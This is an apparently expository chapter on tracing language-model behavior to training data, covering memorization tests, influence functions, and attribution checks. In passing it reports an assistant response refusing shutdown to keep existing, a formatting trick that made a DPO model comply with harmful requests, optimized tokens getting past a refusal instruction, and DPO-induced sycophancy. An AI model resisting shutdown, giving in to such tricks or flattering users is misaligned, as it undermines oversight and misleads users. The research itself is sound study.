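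The search for the shortest prompt works by trial and error. It starts with five random tokens and keeps replacing them, using gradients to choose likely replacements, until the model produces the text or the attempt reaches its step limit. The next attempt uses a prompt that is one token shorter after a success or five tokens longer after a failure. The result is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt, so the method can miss memorized texts.

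The researchers checked the definition on Pythia, a family of open models with a public training corpus. They found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random token sequences. This is expected, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many texts of a given length as shorter prompts, and each prompt produces only one text. News sentences published after the models' training were a more useful check, because a model can partly predict ordinary English. The researchers found no shorter prompts for these either. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they did find shorter prompts for almost half of the famous quotations and for some Wikipedia sentences. Larger models had memorized more of the quotations.

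The test can find text that a system prompt hides. When the researchers told Llama 2 7B Chat not to give famous quotes, it refused a request for one. But adding a few optimized tokens to the request still made it produce a particular 16-word quotation, and this took only slightly more tokens than it did without the instruction.

Fine-tuning can hide a text in a similar way. The researchers trained a small model on 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this second training, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share still had a ratio above 1. An investigator who only asked the questions would have concluded that the model had lost the answers.

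A high ratio has other possible explanations. A prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" produces a very long text that the model can work out without having memorized it. The Wikipedia sentences that passed, such as a stock description of a historic apartment building in Indianapolis, appear many times online. The test can't show which copy the model learned from, or whether it learned the whole sentence or only the pattern. This matters less when the question is only whether the weights contain a text, as in the Munich court case over memorized song lyrics.

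### Deriving an influence function

We can estimate what a document contributed to a response, even if the response doesn't repeat its words, by asking how the model's weights would have differed had the document been left out of training. Statisticians developed a way to approximate this long before language models existed, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to deep learning.

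Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over $N$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the best weights become

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta).$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At the minimum the slope is zero:

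$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(z_i, \theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

This has to stay true as $\varepsilon$ moves away from 0. The sum on the left then changes at the rate $H \, d\theta/d\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, and the other term changes at the rate $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$. The two changes must cancel, so

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

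Moving $\varepsilon$ from 0 to $-1/N$ therefore changes the weights by approximately

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

We can try the formula on a small "model" whose only weight, $\theta$, is its prediction for every example $z$, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best prediction is the mean, so if the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, training gives $\theta^* = 4$. The gradient for the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the Hessian is 1 because the second derivative of this loss is always 1. The formula therefore estimates that removing the 10 changes the prediction by $\tfrac{1}{4} \times (-6) = -1.5$, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would actually give 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

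The estimate is off because removing the 10 also removes its quarter of the Hessian. Dividing by the remaining 0.75 gives the true change, $-1.5/0.75 = -2$. In this model, the formula always gives $(N-1)/N$ of the true change. That is 75% with four examples and 99.9999% with a million, so the error is tiny for one document in a large corpus. It matters again if an investigator wants to remove a large part of the corpus, such as everything about AI.

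An investigator usually cares about the response more than the weights. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the response's log-probability gives

$$\log P_{-z}(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x) \cdot H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

If removing the document would change the response's log-probability by a negative amount, the document made the response more likely. Researchers usually report the effect of adding a copy instead, which reverses the sign. A score of 1 then means that another copy would raise the log-probability by 1, making the response about 2.7 times as likely.

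### Why the Hessian matters, and why nobody can invert it

The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a model has two weights, and raising either by one unit would raise the response's log-probability by 1. The loss has a second derivative of 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. One document has the gradient $(-3, 0)$, so it pushes the first weight up. Another has the gradient $(0, -1)$, so it pushes the second weight up, but less strongly. If we ignore the Hessian, the documents score 3 and 1. If we use it, we divide each score by the second derivative for that weight and get $3/10 = 0.3$ and $1/0.1 = 10$. The first document scores lower because changing the first weight would quickly increase the loss on the rest of the data, so the document can't move that weight far.

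For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which would take up more than 100 million terabytes. The inverse may not exist, because the loss can be flat in some directions, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) deals with the second problem by using a related matrix $G$ that never has negative curvature and adding a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. The inverse $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ always exists, but this slightly changes what the scores mean. They now estimate what would happen if someone started from the finished weights and adjusted them to fit the document a little better or worse, while staying close to the existing weights and outputs. The scores would probably miss the effect of a document that changed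 the course of training early on.

The crudest way to deal with the size of the matrix is gradient similarity, which replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and takes the dot product of the two gradients, as in the scores of 3 and 1 above.

Grosse and colleagues use a more accurate approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately, so it ignores how changes in one layer affect the curvature in another. Within a layer, the gradient for each token is a product of two vectors, the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. If these two vary independently, the layer's part of $G$ splits into two much smaller matrices:

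$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1},$$

where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$, $S$ is the average of $gg^\top$, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its full block would have 4.5 quadrillion entries. $A$ and $S$ together have about 285 million. This much is K-FAC. The "E" stands for a correction to the eigenvalues, which measure the curvature in each direction. EK-FAC keeps the directions that $A$ and $S$ give but measures the curvature along each one again, using gradients sampled from the model.

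Grosse and colleagues applied this only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain most of a model's weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed. Researchers still use much the same method. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, computes its scores with EK-FAC on MLP layers.

TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, shrinks the gradients before comparing them. For a training example or a response $z$, it computes

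$$g(z) = R^{-1/2} P \, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of each weight's gradient, prevents a few weights with huge gradients from dominating the result. $P$ is a random projection that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536. $R$ is a rough Hessian estimated in this smaller space from a mix of training examples and test questions. Including the test questions means that $R$ also reduces the effect of wording they all share. TrackStar then scales each vector to length 1 and takes the dot product of the training example's vector and the response's, so the score runs from −1 to 1. The score can rank documents, but it doesn't estimate how much the log-probability would change.

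### What influence functions found in larger models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models this large, using four with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Even with EK-FAC, they had to compute a gradient for every document they wanted to score. Doing this for the whole corpus would have cost as much as pretraining, which they estimated at millions of dollars, and they would have had to repeat it for each response. To reduce the computation, they tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most relevant words with the prompt and response. They also tried compressing the gradients of dozens of responses so that they could keep them all in memory and compare each training sequence with all of them at once. They searched at least 10 million sequences with this second method. Filtering by shared words takes less computation, but it discards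 influential documents that use different words.

Such documents were important in the largest model. In one example, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says that it wants to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", and one of them was about Anglican churches in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. The larger model had apparently generalized from the theme of these texts.

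The influence was also spread across many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the response. The researchers plotted the scores for eight responses from the 52-billion-parameter model, where no sequence scored above 1 and scores above 0.1 were rare. No single document was responsible for any of those eight responses, so removing the top one would have changed little.

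They also found, surprisingly, that a training sequence had a substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the response. If the prompt asks for the first president of the United States, a sentence that mentions the office before George Washington can have a strong influence. One that names him first has almost none, though a keyword search would rank the two about equally.

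The responses came from an assistant, but the researchers computed the influence scores on pretrained models smaller than the assistant's own. They therefore interpret the results as showing how a response became available to the model before fine-tuning. The scores can't show why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how models learn facts and simple mathematics. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that required doing arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving an equation.

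For each question, the researchers looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. But for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to some of the steps appeared in documents outside the top 500. The models could have learned from those documents, but others influenced their responses more.

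Many of the influential documents showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the top 100 documents for the larger model included a formula or computer code for finding a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions with similar wording that needed no reasoning. So if a model gives a wrong slope, searching the corpus for that number is unlikely to reveal why.

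The 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, and documents containing the exact answers might have ranked highly if the sample had included them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but they can't rule it out. They also left out the fine-tuning data, even though the responses came from fine-tuned models. If the fine-tuning examples taught the models to show their steps, that influence would not appear in the rankings.

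A document that states a fact isn't always one the model learned it from. Chang and colleagues pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text, then searched all 365 million passages for the sources of more than 5,000 facts. For each search method, they checked whether the top 10 passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

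| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient similarity with corrections for size | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than those TrackStar selected. The extra training step somewhat favors gradient methods, because a gradient describes what such a step would do. The step also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect the passage had when the model first trained on it.

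The individual results show how a passage can influence an answer without stating it. Given a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly completed it with "Addis Ababa". The top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Some results were noise, such as a gaming podcast that ranked first for a prompt about the city where Cadillac began.

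Tracing can also show that an answer marked incorrect is defensible. Of 1,592 answers that the researchers had marked as incorrect, 28.5% had a supporting passage among TrackStar's top 10. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park.

### What current libraries can handle

Free software now makes these calculations possible on much larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with only four H200 processors. The table gives their speeds for 512-token sequences and how long the same hardware would take to process a sample as large as Ruis and colleagues' or all 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix.

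| Model size | Sequences per second | 5 million sequences | Olmo 3 pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 4 hours | 1.1 years |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 17 hours | 4.4 years |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 3.6 days | 23 years |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | 10 days | 66 years |

These times are rough estimates. The speeds come from short runs that include some fixed setup work, so a long run would be faster. If speed grew in proportion to the number of processors, 1,024 processors could score the whole mix for a 32-billion-parameter model in about a month, which is still comparable to the 47 days of base training for Olmo 3 Think 32B. A university laboratory could easily score a sample of a few million documents.

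Part of the speed comes from compressing the gradients. In a test of EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model, the LogIX library, which also compresses gradients, processed 24.2 sequences per second. Bergson, which used full-size matrices, processed 0.5, and Kronfluence ran out of memory.

Storing the compressed gradients lets an investigator trace new responses without going through the corpus again, but the files are large. TrackStar's index for 160 billion tokens took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, an index of the Olmo 3 mix would take up about 3,200 terabytes.

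*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recommends TrackStar or EK-FAC for tracing many responses, though their results matched those of retraining much less closely than the results of slower methods that follow the whole training run did. The slower methods need checkpoints from throughout the run. For models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers released only the final weights, outsiders can use these methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

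## Checking whether a data attribution is right

An attribution method ranks every document it scores, so one document always comes first, even if none had much effect. Relevance alone doesn't show that the top documents affected the model, because a keyword search finds relevant documents too. Researchers therefore test attributions by retraining the model without the top-ranked data, by checking whether the scores predict what happens when a model trains on random parts of the data, and by planting facts in the training data so that they know the sources.

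### Retraining without the top-ranked data

The most direct check is to retrain the model without the highest-scoring documents and measure how much less likely the response becomes. Removing the same number of random documents instead gives a baseline, since any change to the data affects the model a little.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, ran a retraining test on factual questions. Their method, also called TRAK, compares compressed gradients and combines the results from several trained models. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on short texts labeled with the facts they state. For 50 questions that the model then answered correctly, they removed one of three sets of texts and fine-tuned again.

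| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those TRAK ranked highest | 34% |
| Those with labels showing that they state the fact | 12% |
| Those most similar to the question in a BM25 keyword search | 10% |

Most answers stayed correct even after the researchers removed every text known to state the fact. A document that states a fact may therefore contribute little to the model's knowledge of it, as Chang and colleagues also found with their extra training step.

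Retraining takes a lot of compute, so these tests tend to be small. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining models from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 training samples, but for only four test samples. The main evaluation used a measure that doesn't require retraining, and randomly chosen training samples scored lowest on it.

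### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests all of a method's scores together. It takes four steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half the documents.
2. Train a model on each subset $S_j$ and measure the outcome $f(S_j)$, such as the log-probability of a response.
3. Predict each outcome by adding up the attribution scores $s_i$ of the documents in the subset.
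4. Compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the outcomes:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Suppose there are four documents, A to D, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1, and we train on every pair.

| Documents in the subset | Sum of scores | Log-probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | −2.0 |
| A, C | 3 | −2.2 |
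| A, D | 2 | −2.1 |
| B, C | 1 | −3.0 |
| B, D | 0 | −3.5 |
| C, D | −1 | −3.4 |

The predicted order is right except for two swaps between neighbors, so the LDS is 0.89. Real scores are often much lower. In one test on image classifiers, TRAK's score was about 0.36 even when it combined 100 models.

An LDS estimate requires training 100 to 500 models, which rules it out for checking attributions to a large model's pretraining data. Like other correlations, it doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. It also rarely tests the effect of removing every copy of a repeated fact, just as ContextCite's random ablations rarely remove every copy of a repeated sentence.

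### Finding planted sources

Retrieval tests don't require retraining the model for each ranking. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it. In one task, each fact was a function that always returned the same value. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact and sometimes added distractors, which were worded like the test question but described a different function. For a fact with 50 documents, they counted how many of those documents were in the attribution method's top 50.

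TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. EK-FAC, the influence function approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%. With distractors, TRAK found almost none of the documents. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues found that averaging over a whole document was part of the problem, since only a few of its tokens state the fact. The usual training loss also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

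$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the log-odds gradient. Using log-odds and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100% in one test.

The changes also helped in a version of Park and colleagues' retraining test. Accuracy fell by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK with log-odds, and by 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC with both changes. However, Park and colleagues measured a 34% fall for TRAK, far more than the 8% found here before the change, so the details of a retraining test can matter as much as the method.

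Finding planted sources is also a different task from predicting how removing them would change the model's behavior. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing.

### Removing a property from the corpus

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) first checked that a set of sentences had taught the model something during pretraining, then tested whether influence methods could find those sentences. Earlier studies of pretraining had mostly assumed that the top-ranked examples were relevant.

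Researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on all the training sentences and another on only the sentences without that property. They tested both models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. When only the model trained on all the sentences passed, they concluded that the sentences withheld from the other model had taught it the difference.

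For those pairs, they scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-).$$

Precision is the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the property. The table gives the best result from any of three influence methods, for models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

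| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "all cars") | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| Question words ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") | 59% | 45% | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86% | 54% | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself", "herself") | 75% | 50% | 30% |
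| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing would get 50% of the grammatical pairs right but far fewer of the facts, which had many possible answers. The 86% comes from a small part of the test, because the filtered model still got 91% of those pairs right. Either the filter missed some examples or the pattern is easy to learn from other sentences.

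K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was the best influence method for all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was the best for facts. Gradient similarity, which ignores the Hessian, was consistently the worst. For reflexive pronouns, all of the top ten keyword search results contained the pattern, probably because the test sentences differed only in the pronoun, which a word search could look for directly. Keyword search also matched the best influence method on question words, but did worse on everything else.

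Many of the top-ranked sentences without the property were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These ranked highly partly because the method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

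The method also needs an incorrect sentence for comparison, which an investigator may have to invent. Rankings made without one were similar to those made with one for facts, question words and quantifiers after "there", but not for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negative.

### Facts without a small set of sources

For facts, the filter removed every sentence it detected that mentioned both things the fact connects. It also removed sentences that mentioned just one, unless that one was very common in the corpus. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points for the Common Corpus model and 3.2 points for the Wikipedia model.

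These net figures understate how much changed. The corpus supported 601 facts well enough to test, and the model trained on the full Common Corpus got about 113 of them right. The model trained on the filtered corpus got 52 of those 113 wrong but about 30 others right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains came from removing competing answers. After training on fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model was less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Of the roughly 660 facts that the full Wikipedia model got right, the filtered one got 261 wrong. Some of these gains and losses may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once.

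Even so, both models got more than half of the known facts right with the obvious sources removed. The filter could have missed sentences that used another name for a person or place. The models could also have inferred an answer from related facts or guessed a common answer, as a model may have done when it placed a man named Alemayehu in Addis Ababa.

If a model can learn something from many kinds of indirect evidence, there may be no small set of documents whose removal would change the response. An attribution method will still produce a top ten even then. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that seemed to depend on particular examples, so a broad trait such as flattery is probably even harder to trace to a few sources. However, their models were small, and larger ones may learn differently.

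### Problems with the theory

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved that this assumption can be relaxed. If training continues long enough with a shrinking learning rate and settles in any local minimum, following an example's effect through every training step gives nearly the same answer as the influence function, and the two can differ only in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression test, the correlation between the two answers rose to about 90% late in training. This result helps explain why influence functions sometimes work on neural networks, but it may not apply to language models, because developers usually stop training them well before they settle.

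Chance differences between training runs are harder to deal with. Models trained on the same data with different seeds can behave differently, as the OLMo copies in the cross-tuning experiment did. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores can also vary widely between seeds. It proposes measuring influence with a hypothesis test of whether adding the document changes the results by more than chance would.

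Suppose a document raises a response's log-probability by 0.01 on average, and the log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across training runs on the same data. A researcher would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue that when a method fails to match a single leave-one-out retraining, the cause is often noise in the retraining and may not be a fault in the method.

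They also point out that a document can affect the spread of results without changing the average much. In a small experiment, removing one training example barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. The LDS would not detect this effect because it tests only average influence.

*MAGIC* (2025) points out that most methods predict how newly trained models would behave on average, but an investigator usually wants to know about one released model. Its method therefore keeps the starting weights and data order fixed, so that only the data changes.

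Adding up the scores of single documents can also greatly underestimate the combined effect of documents that teach the same thing, as it did for the 20 similar updates in the AA-Score example.

### Methods that follow the training run

Trajectory-based methods trace an example's effect through each later update, much as the AA-Score does for a whole training stage. They don't assume that training has reached a minimum, and they can account for when the model saw the example. But they need records from throughout training, and their errors can build up over many steps.

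In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the errors into three kinds: the formula may not match how the developer trained the model, it approximates each step with a straight line, and computer rounding adds a little noise. The mismatch is often large because existing formulas assume ordinary gradient descent, while most developers use AdamW, a version of Adam. The researchers derived a formula for AdamW and compared both it and the existing kind with actual retraining, in which they left one example out of one update and kept everything else the same.

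| Model | Learning rate | Correlation, ordinary formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every test. Smaller learning rates also gave better estimates, because a straight line is a good approximation over a short step. In tests on small image classifiers, the estimates were nearly perfect for examples seen just before the end of training and less accurate for earlier ones. These methods are therefore better suited to a short fine-tuning run than to early pretraining. The largest model Deng and colleagues tested was the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

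### How far the methods agree

Using several methods would be a useful check if they usually agreed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words.

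Methods from different families produced rankings that had little in common. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used word overlap and the other used embeddings.

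Even a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that two methods agree. The test fits a separate prediction rule for each response, and that rule can reverse a ranking, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would still get a high figure. This may be why gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other well even though their rankings had almost no overall correlation.

The families also respond to different features of a text, so "most similar" means something different in each. BM25 often matched repeated instructions in the prompts, while gradient methods sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with answers about when the model's knowledge ends. Neither grouping is necessarily wrong, but Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Even if several methods agree, the attribution could be wrong,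 since related methods can make the same mistake.

### Judging attribution by what it improves

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue for a more practical standard. They say attribution should help developers discover which properties make text useful for training. Developers should then test those properties on new data against methods of choosing text that need less computation, such as simple quality classifiers. Both approaches should get the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution. Their position fails if attribution doesn't lead to better choices under those conditions.

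A plausible ranking of training documents can be a poor guide to which ones to remove. In 2025, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find documents that made a small model toxic. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. EK-FAC had given high scores to toxic passages, but also to common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers targeted small groups of tokens instead, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

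This standard suits a developer deciding what to train on next, but it doesn't establish what caused a past response. A document that taught a model something important may be useless in the next training run because the model has already learned it. Matlin and colleagues accept this distinction and add that a successful change to the data doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right.

### Before naming a document

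An investigator should be able to answer yes to these questions before blaming a particular document for a response:

- Does the document score well above random documents, and does it still do so with another seed or checkpoint?
- Does it rank highly under a method from another family, chosen before seeing the results?
- Has a keyword search turned up copies, paraphrases or other likely sources, and did the investigator test them as a group?
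- Does retraining without the document, or without the whole group, reduce the behavior more than removing the same amount of random data, over several runs?
- Does the rest of the model's behavior stay about the same after the removal?

If the investigator can retrain only a smaller model, the result is evidence about that model, and they should describe the document as a possible source of the larger model's behavior.

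## Finding the fine-tuning examples or rewards behind a behavior

Fine-tuning data is much easier to search than a pretraining corpus. Olmo 3 Instruct's preference training used about 260,000 pairs of responses, so an investigator can score every pair and then retrain to check the result. If the developer has released checkpoints from just before and just after a training stage, the investigator can measure what the stage changed and then look for the examples responsible. Even so, the search often fails, because many behaviors don't depend on any small set of examples.

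### Matching a change in behavior to preference pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a fault that nobody had planted. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B usually refused harmful requests, but after direct preference optimization (DPO), the model complied with many that included a formatting instruction. One test prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, and neither checkpoint complied in 100 samples. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)", the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time, while the SFT checkpoint still never complied.

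The method has four steps.

1. Find prompts on which the two checkpoints behave differently. The researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 on which only the DPO checkpoint complied, and only when there was a formatting instruction.
2. Run both checkpoints' responses through the SFT checkpoint and record the average activation $h$ for each. Subtract the SFT response's activation from the DPO response's, then average over the prompts. The result is the behavior-change vector $b$.
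3. For each training pair, subtract the average activation for the rejected response from that for the chosen one. This gives a vector $d_i$ for the pair.
4. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity.

In symbols,

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[h(x_k, y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - h(x_k, y_k^{\text{SFT}})\big], \qquad d_i = h(x_i, y_{c,i}) - h(x_i, y_{r,i}), \qquad s_i = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\lVert b \rVert\, \lVert d_i \rVert}.$$

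The score $s_i$ runs from −1 to 1. If $b$ is $(3, 4)$, a pair with the vector $(4, 3)$ scores $24/25 = 0.96$, and the same pair with its labels swapped scores −0.96.

The highest real score was 0.59. In each of the top five pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or insulting request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected response refused. OLMo 2's developers made the pairs by sampling answers from a pool of 20 models and having GPT-4o grade them. They used the best-graded answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one, so GPT-4o must sometimes have graded compliance above refusal.

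The researchers then repeated the DPO stage with changed data and measured harmful responses to 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% |

The 63% figure best measures what the top-ranked pairs contributed. Swapping the labels also trains the model toward the opposite behavior, so the 78% figure includes an effect absent from the original data. The last change removes far more data, more than a third of the pairs if the 20 models appeared equally often.

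Scoring all the pairs this way cost about $30 in computing. A gradient-based method cost about $320, and having a language model read every pair cost $500. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, both alternatives reduced the behavior less than this method did, but they reduced it more at the smallest removal tested.

### The same method on sycophancy

The method failed on another side effect of DPO. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a message such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. When they removed the 60,000 top-ranked pairs and retrained, the rate didn't fall.

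The researchers looked for training pairs that showed the behavior and found none. The user made a factual correction in only 11 conversations, and in those the chosen and rejected responses both did what the user asked. Across the dataset, 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view expressed in the prompt. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a false claim, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the pairs would expect training on them to make the model slightly less sycophantic.

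The sycophancy came from the choice of models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses produced a rate of 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues explain this with the DPO objective. If one model $C$ writes every chosen response and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

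$$\ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

which is high for responses that $C$ is much more likely to write than $R$. Training toward this reward could make the model more like $C$ in general, even on prompts unlike those in the data. The researchers trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. More capable teachers also tended to be more sycophantic, so the correlation can't fully separate sycophancy from other differences between the teachers.

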